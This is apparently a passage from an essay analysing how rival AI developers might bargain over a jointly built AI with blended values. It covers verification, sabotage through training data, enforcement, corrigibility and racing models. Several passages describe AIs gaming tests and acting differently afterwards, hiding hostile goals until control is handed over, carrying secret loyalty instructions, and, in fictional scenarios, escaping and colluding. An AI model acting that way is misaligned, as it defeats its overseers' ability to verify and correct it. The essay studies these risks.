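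Earlier stages of training also affect what a model learns from later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Models given identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. A party that watched only the last stage of training would therefore not know what values the model had adopted.

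States that bargain in different languages would also want the AI to follow the blend in both. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages. But Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), which draws on 300,000 real conversations, shows that the values Claude expresses vary by language as well as by model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, the most recent judgement from inside Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results from *Teaching Claude Why*, where some training carried over well but the most obvious kind did not.

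### What can an outside reviewer rule out?

Each party to a blend would be an outside reviewer of the other's contribution. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

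Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for reassurance wouldn't apply to an AI that rivals built to determine the long-term future, because the rivals would want it to be that capable. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, whereas a party to a blend could demand much more access and a more thorough review.

More access creates a different problem, because the evidence may help a rival. METR's reviewers saw a great deal of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help other AI developers. In a negotiation between rivals, the developer asking to see the evidence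 is one of those competitors. A neutral inspector could examine it for both sides and report only a conclusion, but the sides would have to trust the inspector's judgement, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own case, saying that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. If a joint AI recognised that the parties were testing how it trades off their interests, it could give the agreed answers during the test and act differently afterwards.

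Looking inside the model would avoid this problem if anyone could do it well enough. *Interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these workings completely, but over the past year it has moved towards more immediate work, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring models for thoughts they don't write down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering. To read a 60-40 blend directly from a model's parameters, two rivals would need the kind of understanding that both teams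 have stopped treating as their main goal.

### Building the AI together

Dai's plan was to check the joint AI during its construction, because a finished AI could show its rival one program and run another. A fuller version of the plan has four steps:

1. The parties agree on a design for the joint AI.
2. They build it at a site that both of them monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
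4. They retire their original AIs, and the new one pursues the combined goals.

The parties try to arrange each step so that any departure from the plan by one side helps the other. Neither side then has to prove that it is trustworthy.

Parties who watch a network being trained can record all the data, code and random numbers used, and each can rerun parts of the training on its own machines to check that it gets nearly the same parameters. This would show where the parameters came from, but not what values they produce. Dai's argument fits a conventional program much better, because the parties could read the objective in its code.

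Watching doesn't rule out sabotage either. The advice that changed Claude's behaviour came to three million tokens, a tiny fraction of a large model's pre-training data. One side could contribute a similar amount of innocent-looking text that tilts the model in its favour. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that such text could affect what the model learns from everything the parties agree to teach it later.

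A superintelligence would find it hard to fake a mathematical proof of its good faith if each side checked the proof with its own software. But a proof establishes only the statement it proves, and nobody knows how to state "this network weighs A's values and B's at 60-40" precisely enough to prove it. A party could honestly prove something about the training code that has little bearing on what the finished AI will do.

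Secrets complicate the first step. A party with a hidden military advantage might want a larger share because of it, but would lose the advantage by revealing it. Its rival could promise in advance to grant the larger share if a joint check confirms the claim. But keeping the secret safe during the check would require a machine that both parties trust, and they haven't built one yet.

### Handing over control

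The gradual transfer in the third step gives the parties time to find mistakes. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and hands them to the joint AI 10 at a time. After the fourth instalment, the joint AI has 80 units and each side has 60. After the sixth, it has 120 and the two sides have 80 between them. They would need to find any serious flaw before then, while they can still overpower the AI together. An AI with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until the sixth instalment.

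The parties could build a small prototype first, but Anthropic warns that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A flawed AI also might not welcome correction. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models disliked futures in which their strong preferences had changed, although this doesn't show that they would resist retraining.

The fourth step gives each side a temptation to keep its own AI running while the other side shuts its AI down. The parties should therefore shut down the original AIs last, when the joint AI already controls nearly everything and a holdout with few resources can't do much. A side with a secret copy and secret computers would be more dangerous.

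### Can the parties separate values from the rest of a network?

A merger would be easier if each AI's values formed a distinct component of its network. The parties could then take out both components and connect them to a single planning system that maximises the weighted sum of their outputs, without anyone having to write down either utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues found a hint that this might be possible. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, to predict a model's utilities, and the probes worked better on larger models. But a probe can find information about values without showing that the values are separate from the model's knowledge and skills, or that replacing the part where it found the information would change what the model does. Even if such parts could be extracted from two models, they might not fit together, because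 each would take its input in the internal code of its original network.

AIs with separable values might eventually outcompete others because they could merge and cooperate more easily. That would favour AIs with simple aims, such as making paperclips, but it doesn't help builders whose values are complicated and whose current models weren't designed for merging.

### How sure would each side have to be?

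A weaker party faces an extra risk because the stronger one may supply a design and testing tools that the weaker one can't fully understand. The weaker party can insist on a simpler but less capable design, or use only tools it has built itself. It also has less to lose by signing. In the race at odds of 20 to 80, Nash's solution gives the welfarists 33.3 instead of 20. If a faulty blend would be worth 0 to both sides, the welfarists should sign if they think the blend has at least a 60 percent chance of working. The ecologists would get 88.9 instead of 80, so they need to be 90 percent sure.

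These figures assume that the winner of a race gets an AI that does what the winner wants. That is optimistic, given how little METR's reviewers could rule out. If an AI built by one side alone had only an 80 percent chance of serving its builder, the race would be worth 16 to the welfarists and 64 to the ecologists. To accept the blend, the welfarists would then need to be only 48 percent sure that it would work, and the ecologists 72 percent. The ecologists would still refuse if working with a rival made the AI much less reliable than one they built alone.

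## Would the agreement last?

Two rivals may turn down a deal that would benefit both because neither can be sure the other will keep it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identifies this as one of two reasons why rational states might fight a costly war when both would rather settle. The other is private information, which tempts each side to bluff. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. People who meet repeatedly can often punish a cheat the next time, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't. The loser of a race for a decisive AI may also be unable to retaliate.

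Dai gives an example with numbers. Everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with B surrendering unless a ten comes up. But if a ten does come up, A still has its army and would still win nine times out of ten, so it attacks anyway. B then falls with probability

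0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it does better to fight than to accept the roll of the die. B could instead surrender peacefully and be compensated for giving up its one chance in ten, but A can take the compensation back once it is in charge. A guaranteed weight in a joint AI would be this kind of compensation, so it is worth having only if A can't remove it later.

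Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. The rivals could draw lots if they trusted the loser to accept the result. On this view, even if control of a decisive AI can't be divided, that isn't a separate reason to fight.

### How strong can the temptation be?

Fearon also worked out when no peace agreement can hold. Suppose two equal projects measure outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, and a fight would take 10 points from each. If a surprise move gives the side that cheats a 70 percent chance of total victory, cheating yields 60 points on average, so each side needs at least 60 from the deal to have no reason to cheat. Rivals dividing a fixed 100 points can't both get that. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists, however, a compromise on the frontier can give each side about 62, so the deal just holds. If surprise gives an 80 percent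 chance of victory, each side needs 70, and no compromise on that frontier gives both that much.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out every deal. He thought it more often raises the risk of war by leaving less room for agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought this advantage was very large, they had been living at peace with the same weapons. Rival AI projects would have no such record of peace with their technology.

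A rival may also break a deal because it expects to grow weaker. Suppose a trailing project has a 40 percent chance of winning today but will have only 10 percent in a year. The leader can promise it a fair share, but both know the leader will be able to force that share down next year. The trailing project then has a reason to strike now, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think the leader is unusually greedy. As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both of Fearon's causes to states racing for superintelligence and thinks commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

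As a remedy, Fearon proposes that the rising side give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had no reason to attack. Handing chips to a joint AI could work the same way. Once that AI controls nearly everything, B's share no longer depends on A's restraint. But either party could cheat before that point.

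### A secret second project

While the parties are building the joint AI, either could secretly build another one for itself. An appendix to AI 2027 discusses how a rival might detect this. Spies, hackers and satellites are the least reliable, because a country could train an AI on a hidden, well-guarded server. The most reliable method is to switch the chips off and have inspectors check that they stay off, but that means giving up most of the benefits of AI in the meantime, and the joint project needs chips too.

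The appendix also describes a less drastic method, in which each side registers its advanced chips with the other and fits them with devices that report what the chips are doing. Each chip and its device sit together in a sealed box. Both sides help design the devices and supervise their installation, and inspectors regularly check for tampering. Lie detectors might also help if advanced AI can make them much better than today's.

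Each side would still expect the other to hide a few chips. According to the appendix, a hidden cluster with 5 percent of the original computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast, so it would need about 20 years to do what the full set could do in one. This is reassuring if the joint AI is a year from completion, but if the chips must stay off for decades, the side that is better at smuggling and spying gains the advantage.

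The estimate also assumes that a cheating party would have to do its own research. But both sides would have engineers at the joint site who could copy the work, and running a finished AI takes far less computing power than developing one. In the 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals an advanced American model twice. The parties would have to guard the joint AI's files at least as closely as they watch each other's chips.

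Detection deters cheating only if the cheater expects to be penalized. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international body cut off the cheater's access to the computing power and models it controls. States could add stronger measures, from a collective off-switch to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. But if the parties are the only two powers that matter, intervention could start the war they signed the agreement to avoid. The lesser penalties are more credible, but they work only while the cheater depends on something the others control.

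Governments also have to believe the checks will work before they will sign. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, engineers on both sides think the checks would work. But neither government is convinced, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing.

### Tampering at the launch

A party that had built the joint AI honestly could still install a different one on launch day. To prevent this, each side could run the AI's file through a standard program that turns it into a short code, and compare the results. If anyone has changed even one parameter, the codes will almost certainly differ. Matching codes show only that both sides have the same file, so the parties must already be satisfied with the AI's values.

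They also have to know that the machines are running that file. The AIs in the 2026 scenario solve this with "treaty-compliant" chips that can run only the agreed AI. But making enough of these chips takes nearly a year, even with superhuman help.

A few people might also do the tampering without either government knowing. AI 2027 describes how some executives and security staff could give an AI hidden instructions to be loyal to them while it appeared to obey everyone else. A chief executive with authority over one AI could also order it to make the next one secretly loyal. In the story, a committee of executives and officials guards against this by requiring all its members to approve any change to the AI's instructions and letting every member read the logs of how the others use the AI. Two rivals could adopt both rules for a joint project, with each side's own staff reading the logs.

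### Refusing to hand over power

Once the joint AI is running, a party might refuse to transfer the rest of its resources. AI 2027 argues that refusing quickly becomes dangerous for that party. Suppose each side is replacing its old AI with the joint one, and one side backs out when the replacement is 30 percent complete. The defector then has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the joint AI, as well as all of its rival's. If the two sides started with 100 units of strength each, the defector has 70 units against 130.

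The argument is weaker when the parties are unequal. If A starts with 300 units and B with 100, A still has 210 units against 190 when the replacement is 30 percent complete. A loses its advantage only after converting a third of its infrastructure. A should therefore convert that third before B converts anything. B risks little during this stage, because A could already have attacked before it began and only gets weaker as it converts.

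Data centres become harder to hide as the replacement goes on. Once most of a country's infrastructure runs the joint AI, the AI will use that infrastructure to search for them.

Even a government that had converted every data centre could still have an army and nuclear weapons. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), two countries with a treaty enforced by AI would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on both sides was aligned with the treaty. These checks would cover human soldiers only if the machines could defeat them. A country that kept a large human army outside the agreement could still leave the agreement.

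### How two fictional deals are enforced

In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs design both their joint successor and its hardware. Both old AIs disappear, so neither country cheats the other. International monitors can check that the replacement happened, but they can't tell that the new AI serves the old AIs' goals instead of humanity's.

Gatlen, a reader who published a response to the scenario, doubted that the two AIs could make such a deal. The Chinese AI is much less capable, so it could not tell whether the American one was deceiving it about the successor. It might demand a larger share to make up for that risk, and the American AI might refuse. Combining their values could also take so long that humans became suspicious or someone else built a better AI.

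Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, leave the American one in control 40 percent of the time and leave the Chinese one in control 10 percent of the time. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80 percent chance that the American AI survives and a 20 percent chance that the Chinese one does. This would double each side's chance of control. But the lottery has the same problem as Dai's die because, as Gatlen points out, something has to ensure that the loser is deleted, and no stronger third party exists to do it.

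The 2026 scenario relies on several kinds of enforcement in turn. Its two misaligned AIs, one Chinese and one that escaped from America, cooperate at first because neither can seize power without the other. They then threaten war and offer a settlement to a third AI, which works for the United States. They would probably lose the war, but the third AI wants to avoid the deaths it would cause and would rather have a smaller share of the universe than risk everything. The two therefore get 75 percent of space between them.

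Mutual dependence can't protect this larger deal, since the American AI might soon become strong enough to defeat the others. Until the special chips are ready, inspectors shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so nobody can train an AI on them. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 percent, and the United States watches for biological weapons. The economy suffers badly. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the split, runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI development. Even then, its three designers aren't entirely sure they have built the split into its goals.

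The scenario's main author compares Consensus-1 to a government, which people obey partly because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. The AIs can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, but most world leaders are unprotected. They think it enforces only an arms-control treaty, and some of them lose their countries as a result.

The author says the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose to have it hold, largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won. One reader thought the public and the American government would pay too little attention to AI to react as they do in the story. The interim checks also work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand, so rivals who wait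 until they need such checks may not have them.

### When goals or parties change

The joint AI might gradually stop pursuing the agreed blend of goals as it learns after launch. Forethought suggests storing copies of the original AI in several places and reloading one from time to time to explain its goals and check that later versions still share them.

If each party kept its own copy of the original AI, neither could quietly replace the standard. But an AI from the year of signing might not understand one with decades more experience, or the more experienced AI might easily fool it. Under Critch's formula, the parties' weights move with the evidence, so the old copy would also have to distinguish drift from changes the parties had agreed to.

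The parties' own values may change too. If the AI keeps serving what they wanted when they signed, it may end up pursuing aims that nobody still holds, but if it serves whatever they want now, a party can gain by changing its wants. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and to design those of their successors. A party could then make itself care intensely about whatever its rival was about to win, instead of lying about its preferences. The parties could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on how each side's values may develop, and having the AI ignore any other change.

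Governments may change sooner than values do. A democratic government can usually reverse what an earlier one agreed to, and voters may elect it for that purpose. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, most American voters in 2028 want AI to stop. A rival that expects such a reversal will concede less in return for the promise. A joint AI that enforces the deal by itself solves this problem only by taking the choice away from later voters.

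### Who may correct the joint AI?

Safety researchers often want an AI to be *corrigible*, meaning it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai pointed out that this can prevent a merger. If A's staff can correct the joint AI and B's can't, A can reduce B's weight to zero at any time, so the agreement doesn't bind A.

The parties could share or give up the power to correct the AI. The table assumes that both can recognise a flaw and that each considers only its own interests.

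| Who can change the AI | A flaw that harms both | A flaw that favours A | Can A rewrite the deal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A fixes it | A leaves it | yes |
| Either side alone | either fixes it | B fixes it | yes, and so can B |
| Both sides together | they fix it | A refuses to fix it | no |
| Nobody | it stays | it stays | no |

Requiring both sides' consent seems the best of these, because it protects the deal and still lets them fix errors that threaten everyone. The builders could also let either side pause the AI in an emergency without letting it change anything. But a side that suffers less from a pause could use a pause to demand a larger share. A short time limit on each pause would reduce this problem, provided the AI obeyed the limit and neither side could keep starting new pauses.

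The owners may also come into conflict with the AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems and information failures are especially likely in a conflict between humans and AI, partly because people can't easily measure what an AI can do or see how it works. As a joint AI grew stronger, its owners would lose relative power, like Fearon's declining state, and their best option might be to shut it down early, on weak evidence that its goals were bad. But they might not agree to do so in time if each suspected the other of inventing the evidence to escape the deal.

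### Should the deal be permanent?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, even between parties that don't trust each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that AI could enforce some treaties indefinitely. Such treaties could spare both sides the waste of a war or an economic conflict. But the AI would also keep enforcing a bad treaty, and the parties might have left someone out, misjudged what they wanted or chosen a formula that fails in circumstances nobody foresaw. *Convergence and Compromise* lists early, irreversible decisions among the things that could prevent a very good future.

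The usual advice is therefore to put off permanent decisions until people know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) objects that some deals are possible only while both sides are ignorant. Two projects with even odds of winning may both want to share, but a clear favourite has much less reason to, so the parties could lose the deal by waiting for better information.

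Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of that paper, recommends requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, limiting the fraction of future resources they can stake, and providing a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when made.

Applying a permanent blend to only half of all resources would limit the damage from a mistake in the weights, because the other half would remain free for something better. But someone would have to look after that half in the meantime, and the builders would still have a reason to race for it. The rule on cancellation would need a judge, and the side that was doing badly would always have a reason to claim that it had misunderstood.

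A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence aligned to "the good" instead of dividing resources. The reader thought this would solve the problem of enforcement. A joint AI would be less likely to make today's values permanent, but the two countries would have to agree on how it should work out what is good, and they would have the same chances to cheat while building it.

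*How to make the future better* suggests that major new institutions should be explicitly temporary and need renewal after a set period. It cites Intelsat, the American-led organisation that began under interim agreements and built the first global network of communications satellites. For rivals, an expiry date could bring back the problem of the declining state. If B expected to be weaker when the deal expired, it would have a reason to fight beforehand. The parties could avoid this by holding regular reviews but keeping the old terms unless both agreed to new ones, though either side could still block a change the other badly needed.

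Any self-enforcing version of the agreement would also need people to accept an AI that their own government can't overrule. People who let an AI drive their car might still refuse to let one govern them, and a permanent joint AI would come much closer to governing.

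## Would an agreed blend reduce the payoff from racing?

The danger of a race depends partly on how much each side would mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016), where they call a team's dislike of a rival's victory its *enmity*. A blend of values could make a race safer mainly by lowering enmity.

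### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

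A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill, and any of them can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

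Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable it or anyone else is. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety, they all choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

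*s* = µ/(*en*)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety precautions in determining who wins, and enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning. If the result is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero.

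Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.4 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
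| Everyone's | 67% | 35% | 83% | 60% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and extra teams raise it. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.)

In this model, the race is never safer when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. This is a problem for negotiators, because rivals who bargain over power-based weights have to show each other how strong they are. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk rises from 33 to 42 percent when two teams learn each other's capabilities, so failed talks could leave the race more dangerous than before.

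That result may depend on the extreme assumption that the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) added luck to a race between two teams. They found that shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly decide the outcome. In more uncertain races, teams that discover they are far apart slow down, and this outweighs the extra haste of teams that discover they are close.

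Emery and colleagues also allowed for disasters caused by the loser's AI. The more the loser's precautions matter, the riskier the race, partly because each team relies on the other to be careful. Higher enmity still made the race more dangerous, especially when small leads were decisive. Nobody has measured the enmity between real AI projects, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the danger rises with enmity in both models.

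### What a deal does to the gap between winning and losing

Suppose each side values an AI with its own utility function at 1, one with its rival's at 0, and one with the blend at 0.6. Without a deal, finishing first is worth 1 more than finishing second. The table shows how that gap changes when one or both sides are certain to give their AI the blend if they win.

| Who would load the blend after winning? | Winning is worth | Losing is worth | Gap | Enmity |
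|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival, but not you | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| You, but not the rival | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Whoever wins | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the winner can still load its own values, a gap of 0.4 remains even for a side that trusts its rival completely. This case is optimistic because it assumes that a side trusts its rival while planning to cheat it. If both sides plan to cheat and both know it, the gap returns to 1.

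An honest side that expects to be cheated has a smaller gap between winning and losing the race, 0.6, but no more reason to be careful than without a deal. Teams weigh what they gain by winning against what they lose in a disaster, so the model defines enmity as the gap divided by the value of winning. Both are 0.6 here, which makes enmity 1.

The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs disappears only if something enforces the blend on whoever wins. If enforcement works with probability *q*, and the winner otherwise gives the AI its own values, the gap is 1 − *q*, whatever the blend is worth. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ equal to 1, enforcement that works 90 percent of the time cuts the risk of disaster from 67 to 15 percent, while enforcement that works half the time cuts it only to 49 percent.

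A lottery or a division of territory would also close the gap between winning and losing the race if the parties could enforce it on the winner. But a good blend is worth more to both sides than a lottery, so after signing they have more to lose from a disaster.

### A promise from the leader

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader can then afford a safety level of

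*s* = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. They give every team the same enmity, but the enmity in this formula is the runner-up's, since the runner-up decides whether to take the extra risk.

A leader could therefore make the race safer by promising the runner-up a share. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the runner-up's enmity is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so its expected result is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0. If the leader commits to loading the blend, the runner-up's enmity falls to 0.4 and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The leader does better even after giving away 40 percent of the prize, and the runner-up doesn't have to promise anything.

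An agreed blend benefits the leader only while its lead is below 0.6. A leader ahead by 0.7 expects 0.7 without a deal, which is more than the blend could give it. The leader also has to make a binding commitment to the blend before the race ends.

### A choice between two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, presents a model meant to explain why countries race. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one still has some chance *x* of being first, but less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, misuse or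 a war.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because once one country has sped up, both face the cost and the other gains nothing by holding back.

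Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.15. Without a deal, *A* − *B* is 1 and a country gains 0.3 by accelerating, which is more than *c*, so both race. If each trusts the other to load the blend but could still cheat, the gap is 0.4 and a country gains 0.12 by accelerating, which is less than *c*. Both countries could then safely hold back, provided each is confident that the other will. If the blend is fully enforced, neither country gains anything by accelerating, whatever the other does.

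A partly reliable deal can therefore make restraint possible, but not certain. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would also need ways to share information about the dangers and to verify each other's pace of development. Their model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. A government that thinks *c* is 0.05 would still accelerate under the 0.4 gap.

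### Racing for a better bargain

Before the parties sign, the prospect of a deal may do little to slow the race, and may even give the weaker side a stronger reason to race. In the race between animal welfarists, who have a 20 percent chance of winning, and ecologists, who have an 80 percent chance, Nash's solution gives the welfarists 33.3 points. If they race harder and raise their chance to 30 percent, it gives them 43.2. That gain of 9.8 points is almost as large as the 10 they would get from the same effort if no deal were possible.

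| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists get | Ecologists get |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 95.2 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 30% | 43.2 | 81.4 |

On this frontier, a side in the welfarists' position with a chance below about 23 percent gains more from each extra percentage point under the deal than without it. Going from 10 to 20 percent brings it 11.4 points instead of 10. The ecologists would gain less under the deal, with a rise from 80 to 90 percent bringing them 6.3 points instead of 10.

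Research on ordinary arms races has found something similar. Emery and colleagues cite Kydd (2000), in which states that others consider weak tend to arm in private before bargaining so that they can get better terms. In a model by Meirowitz (2008), states prefer to hide their capabilities for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely.

If both sides race harder, their efforts may cancel out, leaving the odds at 20 to 80 and the terms of the deal unchanged. But if the haste adds a 10 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the deal is worth 30 to one side and 80 to the other, instead of 33.3 and 88.9.

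Racing for a better bargain may be less dangerous than racing to launch, because a project can raise its chance of winning by buying chips and hiring researchers, without releasing anything unsafe. But such a race still shortens the time left for safety work, and one side might reach a decisive AI before the talks end and no longer need a deal.

### When should the parties fix the weights?

Weights based on power reward racing until the parties fix them. The parties could therefore sign early, before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose each side is equally likely to end up with a 20 or an 80 percent chance of winning. If they wait to find out and then use Nash's solution, the welfarists get 59.1 on average and the ecologists 58.5. If they sign now, at even odds, the welfarists get 60.8 and the ecologists 63.1. Both do better by signing early, even before counting the harm of the race they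 avoid.

But an early deal is harder to keep. If the ecologists later turn out to have an 80 percent chance of winning, they will have given up an expected payoff of 80 for 63.1, and the parties may not yet have built a way to enforce the deal. The early signatories may also turn out to be the wrong companies or countries.

The parties could instead agree to measure their power on a fixed date and set the weights then. This gives them time to work out how to measure it, but each side would race until that date and could neglect whatever the measure leaves out. If the measure counts chips, for example, a side might buy chips with money it would otherwise have spent on safety.

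Measuring power as of a past date avoids this, because a party can't change its past strength. If the welfarists had a 20 percent chance two years ago, they get a weight of 0.40 and a result of 33.3, however fast they build today. Both sides would still prefer this to racing if the welfarists' present chance is between about 11 and 33 percent. If it has risen to 40 percent, the welfarists will refuse. The method may also work only once, because projects that expect future negotiators to look back at this year's strength have a reason to race this year.

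Weights that ignore power, such as equal weights, remove the motive to race for a bigger share. But the stronger side may refuse them, as the ecologists did when equal weights offered them 75 and they expected 80 from the race. Equal weights can also create a new reason to race. If the welfarists could raise their chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent, the ecologists would expect only 75 from the race and would have no reason to refuse equal weights. The welfarists would then get a certain 50 instead of an expected 20.

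| Basis of the weights | Can a side raise its share by racing now? | Who might refuse or back out? |
|---|---|---|
| Power at signing | yes, until they sign | whoever expects to grow stronger soon |
| An early estimate, before anyone leads | hardly | whoever later takes the lead |
| Power on a fixed future date | yes, until that date | whoever falls behind before it |
| Power on a past date | no | whoever has grown a lot since |
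| Equality | only by making the deal acceptable to the other side | the stronger side |

Measuring power at a past date looks best for rivals whose relative strength has changed little since then. If it has changed a lot, they probably have to use present power, and should then freeze their capabilities during the talks or keep the talks short.

### Projects that arrive late

Two rivals that merge may still face a third project, or one that doesn't exist yet. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. If three teams with an enmity of 1 don't know any team's capability, including their own, and µ is 1, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. A merger of two of them lowers it to 50 percent. The merged team could also gain a longer lead by pooling its skills, which would let it take more care.

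But the merger doesn't make the outsider any less hostile. An outsider whose values are left out of the blend still has an enmity of 1 and may take great risks to catch up. If losers can also cause disasters, as in the model by Emery and colleagues, even an outsider with no hope of winning is dangerous.

The members could offer the newcomer a weight. Suppose A and B have agreed to share everything equally, and each party's utility again grows with the square root of its resources, up to 100. A newcomer, C, has a 10 percent chance of beating the joint AI. Without an agreement, C's expected utility is 10, and A and B expect 63.6 each. If A and B give C 5 percent of all resources, C's utility rises to 22.4 and theirs rises to 68.9 each.

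The offer might also encourage others to start projects. If A and B give a share to anyone with a credible chance of beating them, starting such a project becomes a way to get a share, and each new project adds to the danger. A and B could instead promise outsiders a share in advance, on condition that they don't build a rival AI. C would then get its 22.4 by staying out and would lose it by racing. If A and B gave C the share even if it raced, C would do better to race, because it would expect 10 from its chance of victory and 20.1 from its share if it lost.

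A and B could withhold a secret project's share only if they knew about the project. They would also have to decide how to divide the reserved share among people and countries that never had a project, who might reasonably ask why 5 percent is enough.

### Reasons to race that a blend leaves in place
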